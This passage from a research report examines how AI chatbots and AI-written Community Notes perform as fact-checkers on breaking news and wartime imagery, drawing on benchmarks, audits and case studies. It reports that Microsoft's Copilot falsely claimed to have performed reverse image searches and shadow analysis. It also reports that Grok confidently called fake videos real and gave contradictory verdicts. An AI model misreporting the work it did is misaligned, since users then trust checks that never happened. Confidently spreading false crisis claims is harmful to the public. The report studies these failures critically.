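Li and colleagues warned in their 2025 proposal that AI writers could overwhelm raters. So far, AI notes seem to use raters' time better than human ones do. R Street Institute calculated that AI writers needed 304 ratings for each Helpful note, compared with 908 for people. It also counted 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings, and estimated that about 6,200 of them would succeed if X sent raters first to notes by writers with good records. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that neglected notes are as good as the ones that attracted raters. But prioritising notes this way would suit an emergency, when a backlog of unrated notes does the most harm.

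X's attempt to involve people in the writing has run into the same shortage. Since February 2026 it has offered *Collaborative Notes*, which Grok drafts after an experienced contributor flags a post and then revises in response to ratings and suggestions. This ought to suit breaking news, because an engineer or a resident could supply facts that aren't online yet. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May. Factual corrections and added context were the suggestions most likely to get into the next version, and notes generally improved with revision.

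Collaborative Notes reached Helpful status less often than notes written by people or AI alone, and took longer to get a decision. Each version received an average of about 11 ratings and suggestions (211,850 in total), barely more than the ten ratings that a note effectively needs. X treats every accepted revision as a new note, so each revision leaves fewer raters per version. However, most Collaborative Notes were on posts that had no other kind of note.

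### Fast-moving news

Miller and colleagues write that human notes often do well on topics that are "rapidly evolving or require nuanced awareness". Li and colleagues made a similar point about breaking news in 2025, and Li and Bakker repeat it. The three papers share several authors, and none tested the claim directly.

Li and Bakker's AI program declined to write notes on 6.9% of the posts it examined because it found too little evidence. People later wrote notes on 45% of those posts, and on 12% a human note reached Helpful status. In those cases people found evidence that satisfied raters, either because they knew where to look or because it appeared later. Human writers cited posts on X in 18.7% of their notes, compared with 4.2% for the AI, which tended to cite Reuters, Wikipedia and the BBC. In the first hour after an explosion, a witness's post may exist when a news report doesn't,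 although it is weaker evidence.

The AI's advantage with raters was also smaller on geopolitics and international conflict than on most subjects, at about 7 percentage points compared with 17 on health. R Street Institute found that 13.2% of AI notes on war and conflict gained Helpful status, compared with 7.1% of human ones. That comparison has the same weakness as the overall one, because the AI writes notes only on posts that users have flagged.

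None of these figures covers crises separately. Miller and colleagues break their results down by ten topics, and R Street Institute sorted notes by keywords, but a note about a war may deal with an airstrike an hour ago or a treaty from the 1990s. Measuring whether AI notes are faster in an emergency would require the times of the event, the post and the note. X publishes the time of every note, and each post shows when it was posted.

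*Beyond the Crowd* found that misleading health posts surge around major events such as outbreak announcements, with clear spikes on 14 November 2024 and 29 January 2025. But it calculated the delays for health notes over the whole period, not separately for the spikes. Rating might be quicker on such days because more people are looking at the same posts, or slower because the same volunteers have more notes to rate.

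## How accurate are AI verifiers on news that is only hours old?

Grok replies in about a minute, but its answers about events from the past few hours can be no better than the pages it finds. Chatbots now do well when good pages exist. In February 2026, the best ones correctly answered more than nine in ten multiple-choice questions about the day's news. They did much worse when a question contained a false assumption. Almost no test measures accuracy in the hours before anyone has published an answer.

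### Why a language model struggles with fresh news

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns patterns from a very large collection of text. The collection ends at a date called the *knowledge cutoff*, usually months before the model's release, and contains nothing about later events. The chatbot therefore depends on retrieval to answer a question about this morning's explosion. Its software decides whether to search, writes a query, picks a few pages from the results and composes an answer from them. A mistake at any step can make the answer wrong.

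Soon after a rumour starts, even a search that works perfectly can mislead. Suppose someone asks about the bridge video at 15:00, 50 minutes before the roads authority publishes its photograph of the standing bridge. The search finds the post, many copies of it and perhaps a local website that has repeated the claim, but nothing that contradicts it. If the same person asks again at 16:30, the search can find the photograph, and the chatbot may change its verdict from true to false even though the model is the same.

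Pages published early in a war also contradict one another. After the US and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026, officials, journalists, diplomats and influencers made competing claims from the start, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). ASL19, which works on internet freedom in Iran, judged that manipulated content was far more plentiful and spread far more widely than in earlier conflicts.

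### When chatbots denied the capture of Maduro

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on 3 January 2026. Within hours, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about the capture, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen". Perplexity said the premise was unsupported and suggested that the user had probably come across misinformation. Both answers were *wrong debunks*, verdicts that a true claim is false.

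Wired attributed the errors to the knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for its version of ChatGPT. The Tow Center was not convinced. It asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January and got the right answer, because this time the software searched the web. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the first answer was probably wrong because the software had decided not to search. Chatbots do not search for every question, because searching costs money and makes users wait, and the companies do not disclose how their software decides when to do it.

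One retest cannot show how often this happens, and by 5 January there was far more coverage to prompt a search. But Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it fewer computing resources. This is worrying because the most startling true reports look the most like hoaxes, and crises produce many such reports.

### Same-day questions from the BBC

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots with web search on same-day news from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day they took the top fifteen articles from each of six BBC services: US & Canada (in English), Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Google's Gemini 3 Flash turned each service's daily articles into 25 questions with five possible answers, for a total of 2,100 questions. The questions asked for specific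 details, such as which city hosted the second round of US-brokered talks between Russia and Ukraine, and the wrong options were plausible near misses. All six chatbots answered the same questions at the same time.

For a separate test, the researchers altered a fact in 100 questions. The last two columns of the table give those results.

| Chatbot | Correct on the 2,100 questions | Correct when the question had a false premise | False premises noticed |
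|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

The scores in the second column are a real advance on those from RealTimeQA, an earlier test built from weekly English-language news quizzes, where the best systems scored about 60% in 2022 and a little over 80% in 2024. The gap of less than one point between Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 means little, especially as Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions.

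Chatbots score higher on multiple-choice questions because the right answer is always among the options. On 6 April 2026 the team asked one day's questions with and without options. The chatbots got 86.9% right with options and about 70% without, as judged by three AI models that all agreed on 95% of the answers. Without options, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by 11 percentage points, Grok 4's by 13 and GPT-4o mini's by 22. Subtracting those gaps from the two-week scores would leave Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 at a little over 80%. The adjusted scores are a better guide to ordinary use, since people asking about a rumour don't supply five possible answers.

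#### Most errors came from the search

The six chatbots gave 1,497 wrong answers. In 38.8% of them, the search found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7% it found a page on the same subject with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right page. Three AI models sorted the errors by majority vote, and all three agreed on little more than half, so the category boundaries are rough, but search errors are too far ahead for that to matter.

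One question was about the share of the world's merchant seafarers who are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but a chatbot found an English-language industry page with the usual figure of 10–12% and answered 10%. In a crisis, a chatbot might similarly rely on a page that gives the death toll from two hours earlier or from a different explosion in the same city.

When the researchers switched off web search for the US & Canada questions, accuracy fell from between 89% and 97% to between 51% and 61%. Guessing would score 20%, but many questions concerned running stories that the models had partly learned about in training. Grok 4's accuracy fell the most, with its errors rising from 0.8 to 12.2 out of 25 questions a day, so its high score depended on its search engine. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a similar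 pattern for older claims. Fifteen models struggled to predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 political claims, but did better when researchers supplied good evidence.

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. The models read and wrote Hindi fluently, but their searches often returned English pages, and they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Some of the gap arose because BBC Hindi runs more local stories, which are harder in any language, and because the researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States. The gap still matters in a disaster, because when an embankment breaks in Bihar, for example, the first reliable account will probably be local and in Hindi.

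#### Why the BBC is a favourable source

The BBC had already published the answer to every question in the main test, and other outlets usually had too. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 85% and 90% while almost never citing the BBC, which restricts AI companies' use of its pages, so they must have found the same facts elsewhere. The test therefore began after the evidence delay was over, which in the bridge example is like asking the chatbot only at 16:30 rather than at 15:00.

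The main test therefore had no option for "nobody knows yet", which was the accurate verdict on the false name at Southport for most of a day. Grok's answers on X suggest it seldom gives that verdict. Wack and Warren classified its answers on 24,439 posts. Grok called 40.0% of the posts true and 37.9% false, and gave a mixed or non-committal answer on 20.0%. On the other 2.1%, it declined, said it could not verify the claim or replied about something else. Many of the posts must have concerned settled matters, and some of the mixed answers probably expressed doubt, but 2.1% still looks low for a sample whose largest named topic was war and geopolitics.

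### Questions that contain a mistake

People who ask about a rumour often assume part of it is true. To test how AI verifiers handle such questions, Suzgun's team changed one fact in each of 100 questions drawn from the US & Canada service over four days, and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". One question, about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe that killed nine people, asked who made up the group of six *survivors*. One of the options was the BBC's description of the nine dead.

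The four chatbots in this test scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions from the same four days. On questions altered to include a false premise, they scored 19% to 70%, and random guessing would score about 17%. GPT-5 accepted the false premise and built its answer on it 64% of the time.

*Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary for Stanford HAI by two of the researchers, distinguishes noticing a mistake in the question from getting the answer right. Gemini 3 Pro noticed most often but then chose the right option only 55% of the time. Grok 4 noticed less often but scored highest, because its search tended to find the correct facts anyway. Noticing matters more for checking rumours, because someone who asks why the police are hiding that the Southport attacker came by boat mainly needs to hear that he was born in Cardiff.

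The test was deliberately hard, and it was limited to English and to 100 questions for each chatbot. Its questions were also more like leading questions than the usual request on X. A person who asks "is this true?" has already expressed doubt, which leaves the chatbot less of a false premise to accept. GPT-5 would presumably have done better than 19% on questions in that form.

### Audits with claims already known to be false

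NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the news. It tests each claim with a neutral prompt, a prompt that assumes the claim is true, and a prompt that imitates someone trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Axios, *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, 2025). *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) reports the results for June 2025, the month of the Israel-Iran war. Of 330 answers from 11 chatbots, 94 repeated the false claim, 38 gave no real answer and 198 debunked it.

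Six days after a claim appeared that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran, 6 of the 11 chatbots repeated it as fact, and the X accounts of Grok and Perplexity also called it true. The claim rested on a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 showing a plane run by Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline, apparently over Iran. The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au had both carried the story, so a search that favoured established outlets would have found support for it.

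NewsGuard checked the flight numbers in the tracking records and emailed Flightradar24, whose spokesman confirmed that no Cargolux plane had entered Iranian airspace. Cargolux also published a denial. None of the chatbots in the audit could have sent that email, but a more thorough search might have found the denial once it was online.

The monthly results vary a good deal.

| Audit | Chatbots | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer |
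|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 11 | 28.5% | 11.5% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% | 5% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% |
| January 2026 | 11 | more than 28% | not stated |

The July figures come from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), and the January ones from NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The fall in July may be weak evidence for NewsGuard's view that heavy breaking news caused more errors in June, because the August rate was higher than in either month. Each audit also seems to rest on about ten claims, so one or two hard ones can move the total by several points. The averages also hide wide differences between products. In August, the chatbot from Inflection, a smaller company, repeated false claims in 57% of its answers, and Google's Gemini did so in 17%.

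These rates overstate the errors a sincere user would encounter, because a third of the prompts are written as if by a bad actor and another third assume the claim is true. But the audits are also too lenient in one respect, because they test only false claims. A chatbot that rejected everything would get a perfect score, and errors like the one about Maduro would not show up.

NewsGuard's overall "fail rate" (40% in June) counts both answers that repeat a false claim and answers that decline to judge it. That is reasonable for a claim somebody has already disproved, but in the first hour of a crisis declining is often right. In August 2024 the chatbots declined many questions about news and politics, and repeated false claims in 18% of their answers. By August 2025 they had stopped declining altogether, and repeated false claims in 35%. The companies also added web search during that year,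 so greater willingness to answer was not the only change.

Results on older claims are better. In August 2026 NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that chatbots had done "surprisingly well" on 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. All of those narratives had first appeared by July, so fact-checkers had had weeks or months to publish evidence against them. (Planting false sources for chatbots to find is a separate problem, and a later section deals with it.)

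#### Forum AI's count of errors

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a broader audit from May 2026. The company put 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, the economy and other subjects to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and collected 12,542 answers. It scored them with AI judges that it had adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

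This looks hard to square with Suzgun's 95%, but the two tests count differently. Suzgun's questions each ask for one fact, whereas Forum AI marks a whole answer wrong if any fact in it is wrong. Suppose an answer contains 20 facts and each has a 98% chance of being right:

chance of at least one error = 1 − 0.98^20 = 33%

So a chatbot could be very reliable on individual facts and still make a mistake in a third of its long answers. Some of those mistakes, such as a share price wrong by a few dollars, would be harmless in a crisis, but others would not. In an answer about tensions between the US and Iran, Grok said US assessments had found that Iran no longer had an effective navy, air force or advanced air defences, when public reporting described them only as degraded.

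The chatbots also rank differently in the two tests. ChatGPT was the most accurate in Forum AI's audit, while GPT-5 came fifth of six in Suzgun's. OpenAI released newer models between the tests (Forum AI mentions GPT-5.5), which may partly explain the difference, as may the length of the answers. Neither ranking is a good basis for choosing a chatbot for emergencies.

Forum AI's most widely quoted figure, that 90% of answers about US elections failed, counts political bias and poor sources as well as factual errors. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a figure of nearly 36% for facts alone. A European Broadcasting Union study found that four AI assistants misrepresented the news in nearly half their answers, but it also marked them on context, sourcing and the separation of fact from opinion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review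 Middle East's *AI Chatbots Get Nearly Half of News Content Wrong, Study Finds*. Neither audit was restricted to breaking news.

### How Grok compares with professional fact-checkers

The tests so far used questions that researchers wrote. Renault, Mosleh and Rand instead collected the requests that people on X sent to Grok and Perplexity in 2025. Their total changed as they revised the paper, from almost 1.4 million to 1.67 million and then to 1.56 million in the September 2026 version, now titled *Fact-checking using AI*. Wack and Warren cite the last figure. Indicator noted that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message users sent Grok in its first six months on X.

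The main finding on accuracy has also changed. In an earlier version, *@Grok Is This True?*, human fact-checkers rated 100 of the posts. Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, both significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another (64.0%). According to Wack and Warren's summary, the newest version uses 188 posts and three hired professionals. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). On 188 posts, that gap amounts to fewer than three posts. The newer result uses a larger sample and should replace the older one.

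If trained fact-checkers disagree on four posts in ten, many of the posts must be vague, partly true or hard to settle, and no checker could score much above 60% by this measure. Grok's score of 58% therefore does not mean it was right only 58% of the time, and the comparison cannot show that Grok is accurate on clear-cut claims either.

In a second comparison, Wack and Warren checked Grok's true or false verdicts on 19,042 posts against Community Notes, the corrections that X displays on posts. Grok called 51.4% of the posts true, and 1.6% of those later got a note, compared with 7.0% of the posts it called false.

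called true, then corrected: 19,042 × 51.4% × 1.6% ≈ 157

called false, then corrected: 19,042 × 48.6% × 7.0% ≈ 648

share of corrected posts that Grok had called true: 157 ÷ (157 + 648) ≈ 20%

In 37.4% of the notes on posts that Grok had called true, the volunteers added context or disputed a side issue and left the main claim alone. Excluding those notes, Grok had accepted about one in eight of the posts that volunteers later corrected. Notes can also be wrong, and because X displays them only on misleading posts, this method cannot detect cases where Grok called a true post false.

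Accuracy also depends on which bot a person asks. On posts that both had rated, Grok and Perplexity agreed 52.6% of the time, and on 13.6% one called the claim true and the other false. *@Grok Is This True?* also found that versions of Grok reached through xAI's programming interface (API) agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. Most of the tests in this section used APIs, including the one by Suzgun's team, so the 95% for Grok 4 may not apply to the bot that people tag under a post. Full Fact, which also tested Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok through APIs, pointed out that outsiders cannot tell which version of a chatbot people are using in an app.

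Renault, Mosleh and Rand showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans in a survey experiment, and their beliefs became more accurate by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checking. Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew a verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. On X, users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. After a politically motivated attack, some people may therefore accept or reject a verdict based on which company's bot gave it.

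### Results from models that companies have since replaced

Companies replace their models faster than researchers can test them. Renault, Mosleh and Rand's newest comparison covers Grok-3, and Suzgun's covers Grok 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In May 2026 NewsGuard was testing ChatGPT-5.2, although Forum AI's audit already included GPT-5.5. Nobody appears to have repeated the same-day BBC test on current models.

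Newer models will probably score higher on it, because a more capable model can write better search queries, choose better pages and keep looking when the first results contain too little information. Better reading would help little, since misreading caused only 3.3% of the errors. None of these improvements would help if no page contained the answer yet.

To measure accuracy on news that is only hours old, researchers would have to ask chatbots about the same rumour every hour during a crisis and count "cannot be verified" as correct until the evidence arrives. For the false name circulated for the Southport suspect, the correct verdict would have changed to "false" when the police issued their denial. Researchers would need the chatbots and scoring rules ready beforehand, because search results change by the hour and the test can't be rerun a week later.

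## Can AI verifiers tell what wartime images and videos show?

Many wartime rumours are pictures with a caption, and the caption's claim about where and when the picture was taken is usually what needs checking. Chatbots check these claims badly without help. The best can often name the city in a clear street photograph, but they rarely find the earlier copy that shows a clip is old. In recent wars, chatbots have mistaken fake videos for real ones and current footage for old. Many of their correct verdicts repeated an existing fact-check or Community Note.

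### How people verify footage

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli attack on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites the provincial governor as saying it happened at 10:45 local time. A video of a crowd outside a partly collapsed building soon circulated. In New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026), a journalist who specialises in public images and data describes checking the video.

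The journalist first looked for earlier copies by running screenshots from several points in the video through the *reverse image search* of Google, Bing and Yandex, which looks for matching pictures online. The searches found none from before 28 February. In other cases, this step is enough to show that a video is old. PolitiFact found that a video of a large explosion, which X users linked to the Iran war, showed a chemical warehouse in Tianjin, China, in 2015.

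The next step was *geolocation*, which means matching buildings and landmarks in a picture with satellite images or street photographs. A source had said that the school stood beside a naval base on Resalat Boulevard. The base belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. The journalist spent about 30 minutes following the road on Google Earth and OpenStreetMap, looking for the same trees and building outline. Meanwhile, someone on Telegram had matched the trees, the kerb and the building, which sped up the work. Three people independently arrived at the same coordinates.

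Shadows can show when someone filmed a scene, as the Centre for Information Resilience explains, though only in daylight and only if a shadow is visible. The sun's height at noon depends on the latitude and the date. A false claim about the Minab video, which Grok repeated, was that it showed the aftermath of a school attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, on 16 December 2014. For a pole three metres high, the shortest shadow of the day would be

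Minab, 28 February: sun at 90 − 27.1 − 8.0 = 54.9°, shadow 3 ÷ tan 54.9° = 2.1 metres

Peshawar, 16 December: sun at 90 − 34.0 − 23.3 = 32.7°, shadow 3 ÷ tan 32.7° = 4.7 metres

In each line, the last number subtracted is the sun's angle south of the equator on that date. If a pole in the video cast a shadow shorter than one and a half times its height, the scene could not be Peshawar on that day. Software can make this check without a chatbot. A 2018 system caught 91.5% of falsified photographs by estimating the sun's position from a single shadow and comparing it with the claimed time and place.

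Landscape and weather can also reveal a false caption. Some supporters of Iran's former monarchy claimed that a failed IRGC missile had hit the school, and posted a picture of the supposed launch. The picture showed snow-capped mountains, which aren't visible from Minab, and another researcher traced it to Zanjan, roughly 800 miles away.

Some facts can only come from people. Amnesty International spoke to a Minab resident and cites CCTV footage of the strike. RNZ (2025) reported that AFP settled the origin of a fake photograph with over a million views by finding the man who made it, a web developer in the Philippines who said he had done it "for fun".

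### Which of these steps a chatbot can perform

Chatbots have been poor at finding earlier copies of photographs, though this ought to be easy for a machine. In August 2025 Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* described a Tow Center test of seven chatbots on ten press photographs. The researchers asked for each photograph's place, date and photographer, which a fact-checker could find fairly quickly with a reverse image search. Of 280 answers, 14 (5%) got all three right.

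The chatbots did badly because most of them turned the picture into a written description and searched for that, rather than running a reverse image search, which compares colours, shapes and textures. One matched its description of a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling, photographed after the 2023 earthquake in Morocco, to a shelled kitchen in Ukraine. Grok identified a photograph of a flood in Valencia, Spain, as Venice because someone in it wore a "Venice Beach" shirt. GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run a true image search and did best, with just over a quarter of its answers fully right.

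Every chatbot in the test also called at least one real photograph AI-generated. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters picture from Gaza because it found no copy in the news, although Reuters had published the picture. This reasoning is especially bad in a crisis, when a genuine new photograph has no earlier copies to find. Microsoft's Copilot falsely claimed to have done reverse image searches and shadow analysis.

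Chatbots are better at reading signs and recognising places. Most of those in the Tow Center test read out-of-focus text in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest and used it to find the exact location. In the same month, the investigative group Bellingcat tested 24 models on its researchers' holiday pictures. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Google's AI Mode did best, GPT-5 did much worse than an older OpenAI model, and most of the models invented an answer at least once. On another set of images, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right city 79% of the time and GPT-5 67%, according to The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open source AI geolocation to near parity*.

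Identifying the right city is often enough to expose an old clip from another country, but it won't show which building was hit. In September, *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested five newer models on more precise locations, asking whether each of 100 street photographs from 30 cities was taken within 150 metres of a named place. Some of the named places were correct, and others were 150 metres to 6 kilometres away. As a check, the study also paired place names with photographs from another continent.

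| Model | Accepted a correct place | Accepted a wrong place nearby | Accepted a photograph from another continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 35.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 13.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 70.4% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 44.4% | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | 18.1% |

If half of all the places people claimed were wrong, the share of Gemini's "yes" answers that were mistaken would be

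35.1 ÷ (93.5 + 35.1) = 27%

and for Claude Opus 5 it would be 22%. The models gave no useful warning, since they stated 83.8% of their wrong acceptances with a confidence of at least 0.8 out of 1. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, at 9.8%. The last column is much more encouraging for crises, where the usual trick is to pass off one country's footage as another's. However, these were ordinary daylight street scenes, without smoke, rubble or a shaking camera.

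In a second test, the same researchers added a true but rough hint to each question, of the form "I took this near X". At places the models mostly could not identify unaided, and with hints up to 3 kilometres off, the median answer was exactly as far from the true location as the hint was, so in effect the models repeated the hint. Warning them that the hint might be inaccurate raised accuracy by 3.9 percentage points at recognisable places and made no significant difference at the others. A caption on a war video gives a chatbot the same kind of hint, and the caption may be false.

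Alex Mahadevan, of the journalism institute Poynter, recommends asking chatbots narrow questions about what is visible, such as what any text in the frame says or what is too blurred to identify. In ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (2026), he advises against asking "Is this real?", which is what most people want to know, because it pushes the model to guess beyond the image.

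Specialised detection programs also make mistakes. In April and May 2026, NewsGuard tested five tools sold for detecting AI images on 15 authentic photographs related to the Iran war. The tools wrongly labelled the photographs as AI-generated in 10 of 75 checks (13%), and one tool made six of those ten errors.

### The fake airport video of June 2025

During the Israel-Iran war, an X user posted an AI-generated video that he said showed Ben Gurion airport in Tel Aviv. It drew 6.8 million views. He insisted that the video was real, challenged viewers to check it with Grok, and tagged the bot himself. Grok replied that the video was probably fabricated. Users kept tagging Grok, 353 times in all by DFRLab's count, and it replied 312 times.

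Grok's replies contradicted one another, sometimes within the same minute. Some denied that the airport had been destroyed, while others confirmed the damage and blamed a missile that the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had fired at Ben Gurion on 4 May. Still others placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Euronews (2025) quotes a reply that identified it as Mehrabad airport in Tehran after Israeli strikes on 13 June. Grok also reported seeing the words "Gaza" and "Beirut Airport" in the video, but the only text in it was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

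Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of Grok's replies endorsed the video as showing damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Counting replies that confirmed the damage but named another airport, the figure was 34%. So if two people asked separately, and each reply was an independent draw, the chance that one would hear the video was genuine footage of Tel Aviv and the other would not was

2 × 0.31 × 0.69 = 43%

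A bot that gives inconsistent answers is worse in one respect than a bot that is always wrong, because a person can keep asking, or look through other people's replies, until they find an answer that suits them.

The earliest screenshot showing the note is from 2:39 p.m. US Eastern time. Grok began citing the note at 2:40 p.m. and cited it 67 times in calling the video inauthentic. The note may have been visible a little before that screenshot, but Grok evidently picked it up very quickly. Grok's answers improved because people had written and rated a correction, but even then it told some users that the footage looked real.

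Grok did much better on a rumour that had no picture to interpret. An X post claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 replies about the post and found that Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim, which was the right verdict.

### How true reports make a false video plausible

A second fake video from the same war showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv after a supposed Iranian strike. Grok repeatedly called it real, citing reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those reports were accurate, since Iran had struck Israel, but none of them mentioned the video.

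The mistake comes from how a chatbot searches. It turns the video into a description such as "buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv" and looks for pages about that. During a war it finds many, and it treats their agreement with the caption as confirmation that the video is real. But people who make fake war footage usually depict well-known attacks, so those pages would exist even if the video were fake.

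Suppose someone thinks that a clip is as likely to be fake as genuine. If it is genuine, news reports of an attack on the city certainly exist. If it is fake, assume that they exist nine times out of ten. Finding the reports then changes the chance that the clip is genuine from 50% to

1 ÷ (1 + 0.9) = 53%

If a copy of an image or video dates from before the war, it can't show the war. Fact-checkers therefore look for earlier copies first. Grok's searches for matching news did little more than confirm that there was a war.

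Grok was still making this error nine months later. In March 2026 it insisted that an AI-generated video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv was real and cited Newsweek and Reuters, according to TechBriefly's *BBC Verify U.S. Iran conflict sees record breaking deepfake content* (2026). Its answers could also depend on the language of the question. ASL19 describes a fake video of missiles raining down that Grok called real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel when asked in English, but linked to Gaza when asked in Arabic.

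Chatbots can also misidentify old footage. During the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, Grok identified an old video of Khartoum airport, in Sudan, as a missile strike on Pakistan's Nur Khan air base. It also identified footage of a burning building in Nepal as probably showing Pakistan's response to Indian strikes, according to Arab News' *How AI chatbot Grok sowed misinformation during India-Pakistan military conflict* (2025).

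### Full Fact's before-and-after trial

DFRLab's figures cover one bot and a few videos. Full Fact began a broader trial in February 2026. Just before publishing an article, its reporters asked Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro) a neutral question about the claim, then asked again after publication. The first answers show how well the chatbots do without Full Fact's work, and the second show whether they find and use it.

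In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors. Its published list has 33 entries from before publication and six from after, and several entries cover more than one chatbot. Of the 33 earlier entries, 27 concerned pictures or video. Fourteen of these involved AI-made, edited or otherwise fake images that a chatbot took for real or misread, and eleven involved real footage that a chatbot misidentified. The other two involved a video game clip and a scene from an Egyptian television series. Grok was wrong in 23 of the 33 entries, ChatGPT in nine and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven.

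| Picture or video | Wrong before the article | After the article |
|---|---|---|
| Fake image of a damaged Ryanair cabin window | Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro called it real | All corrected |
| AI image of Jewish charity ambulances on fire in London | Grok called it real | Corrected, citing Full Fact |
| Green Party campaign video in Bengali | Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash called it an election celebration | Both corrected |
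| AI image of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro called it real | Grok corrected; both Gemini models still wrong |
| Fake picture of a human chain round an Iranian power plant | Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash called it real | Grok still wrong |
| Video of a market fire in the United Arab Emirates in 2020 | Gemini 3.1 Pro called it AI-generated | Still wrong |
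| Video of a London march in September 2025 | ChatGPT and all three Gemini models dated it to May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro still wrong |

The list shows that errors persisted on five of the 33 claims. The sixth later error was a new one, in which Grok corrected a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but denied in the same answer that he was mayor. So publishing a fact-check usually helped but did not guarantee a right answer. Full Fact counted errors without saying how many questions it had asked, so the trial gives no error rate. The trial also covered only claims that Full Fact had thought worth an article, which are probably harder than what people usually ask about.

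OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its API, which differs from the ChatGPT that consumers use, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. The second objection is more serious because a model that receives a link may never see the picture, so the trial may have partly measured whether the model could open the post. But people who doubt a post often paste the link too.

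Google said that the study had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tested them there. Google ran this test after Full Fact contacted it, when the debunking articles were already online, so the retest is weak evidence of what Gemini would have answered on the first day. Two of the five errors that persisted also came from 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three Gemini models. X did not respond.

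Grok, at least, has made the same kind of mistake in public. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that the bot told X users that a fire near Glasgow Central Station was in Tel Aviv. Grok also told them that a real photograph of the fire was AI-made. In the trial, ChatGPT matched the Glasgow video to a clip that an Israeli news outlet had supposedly posted in October 2024, and named a street.

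### Factnameh and the Minab school footage

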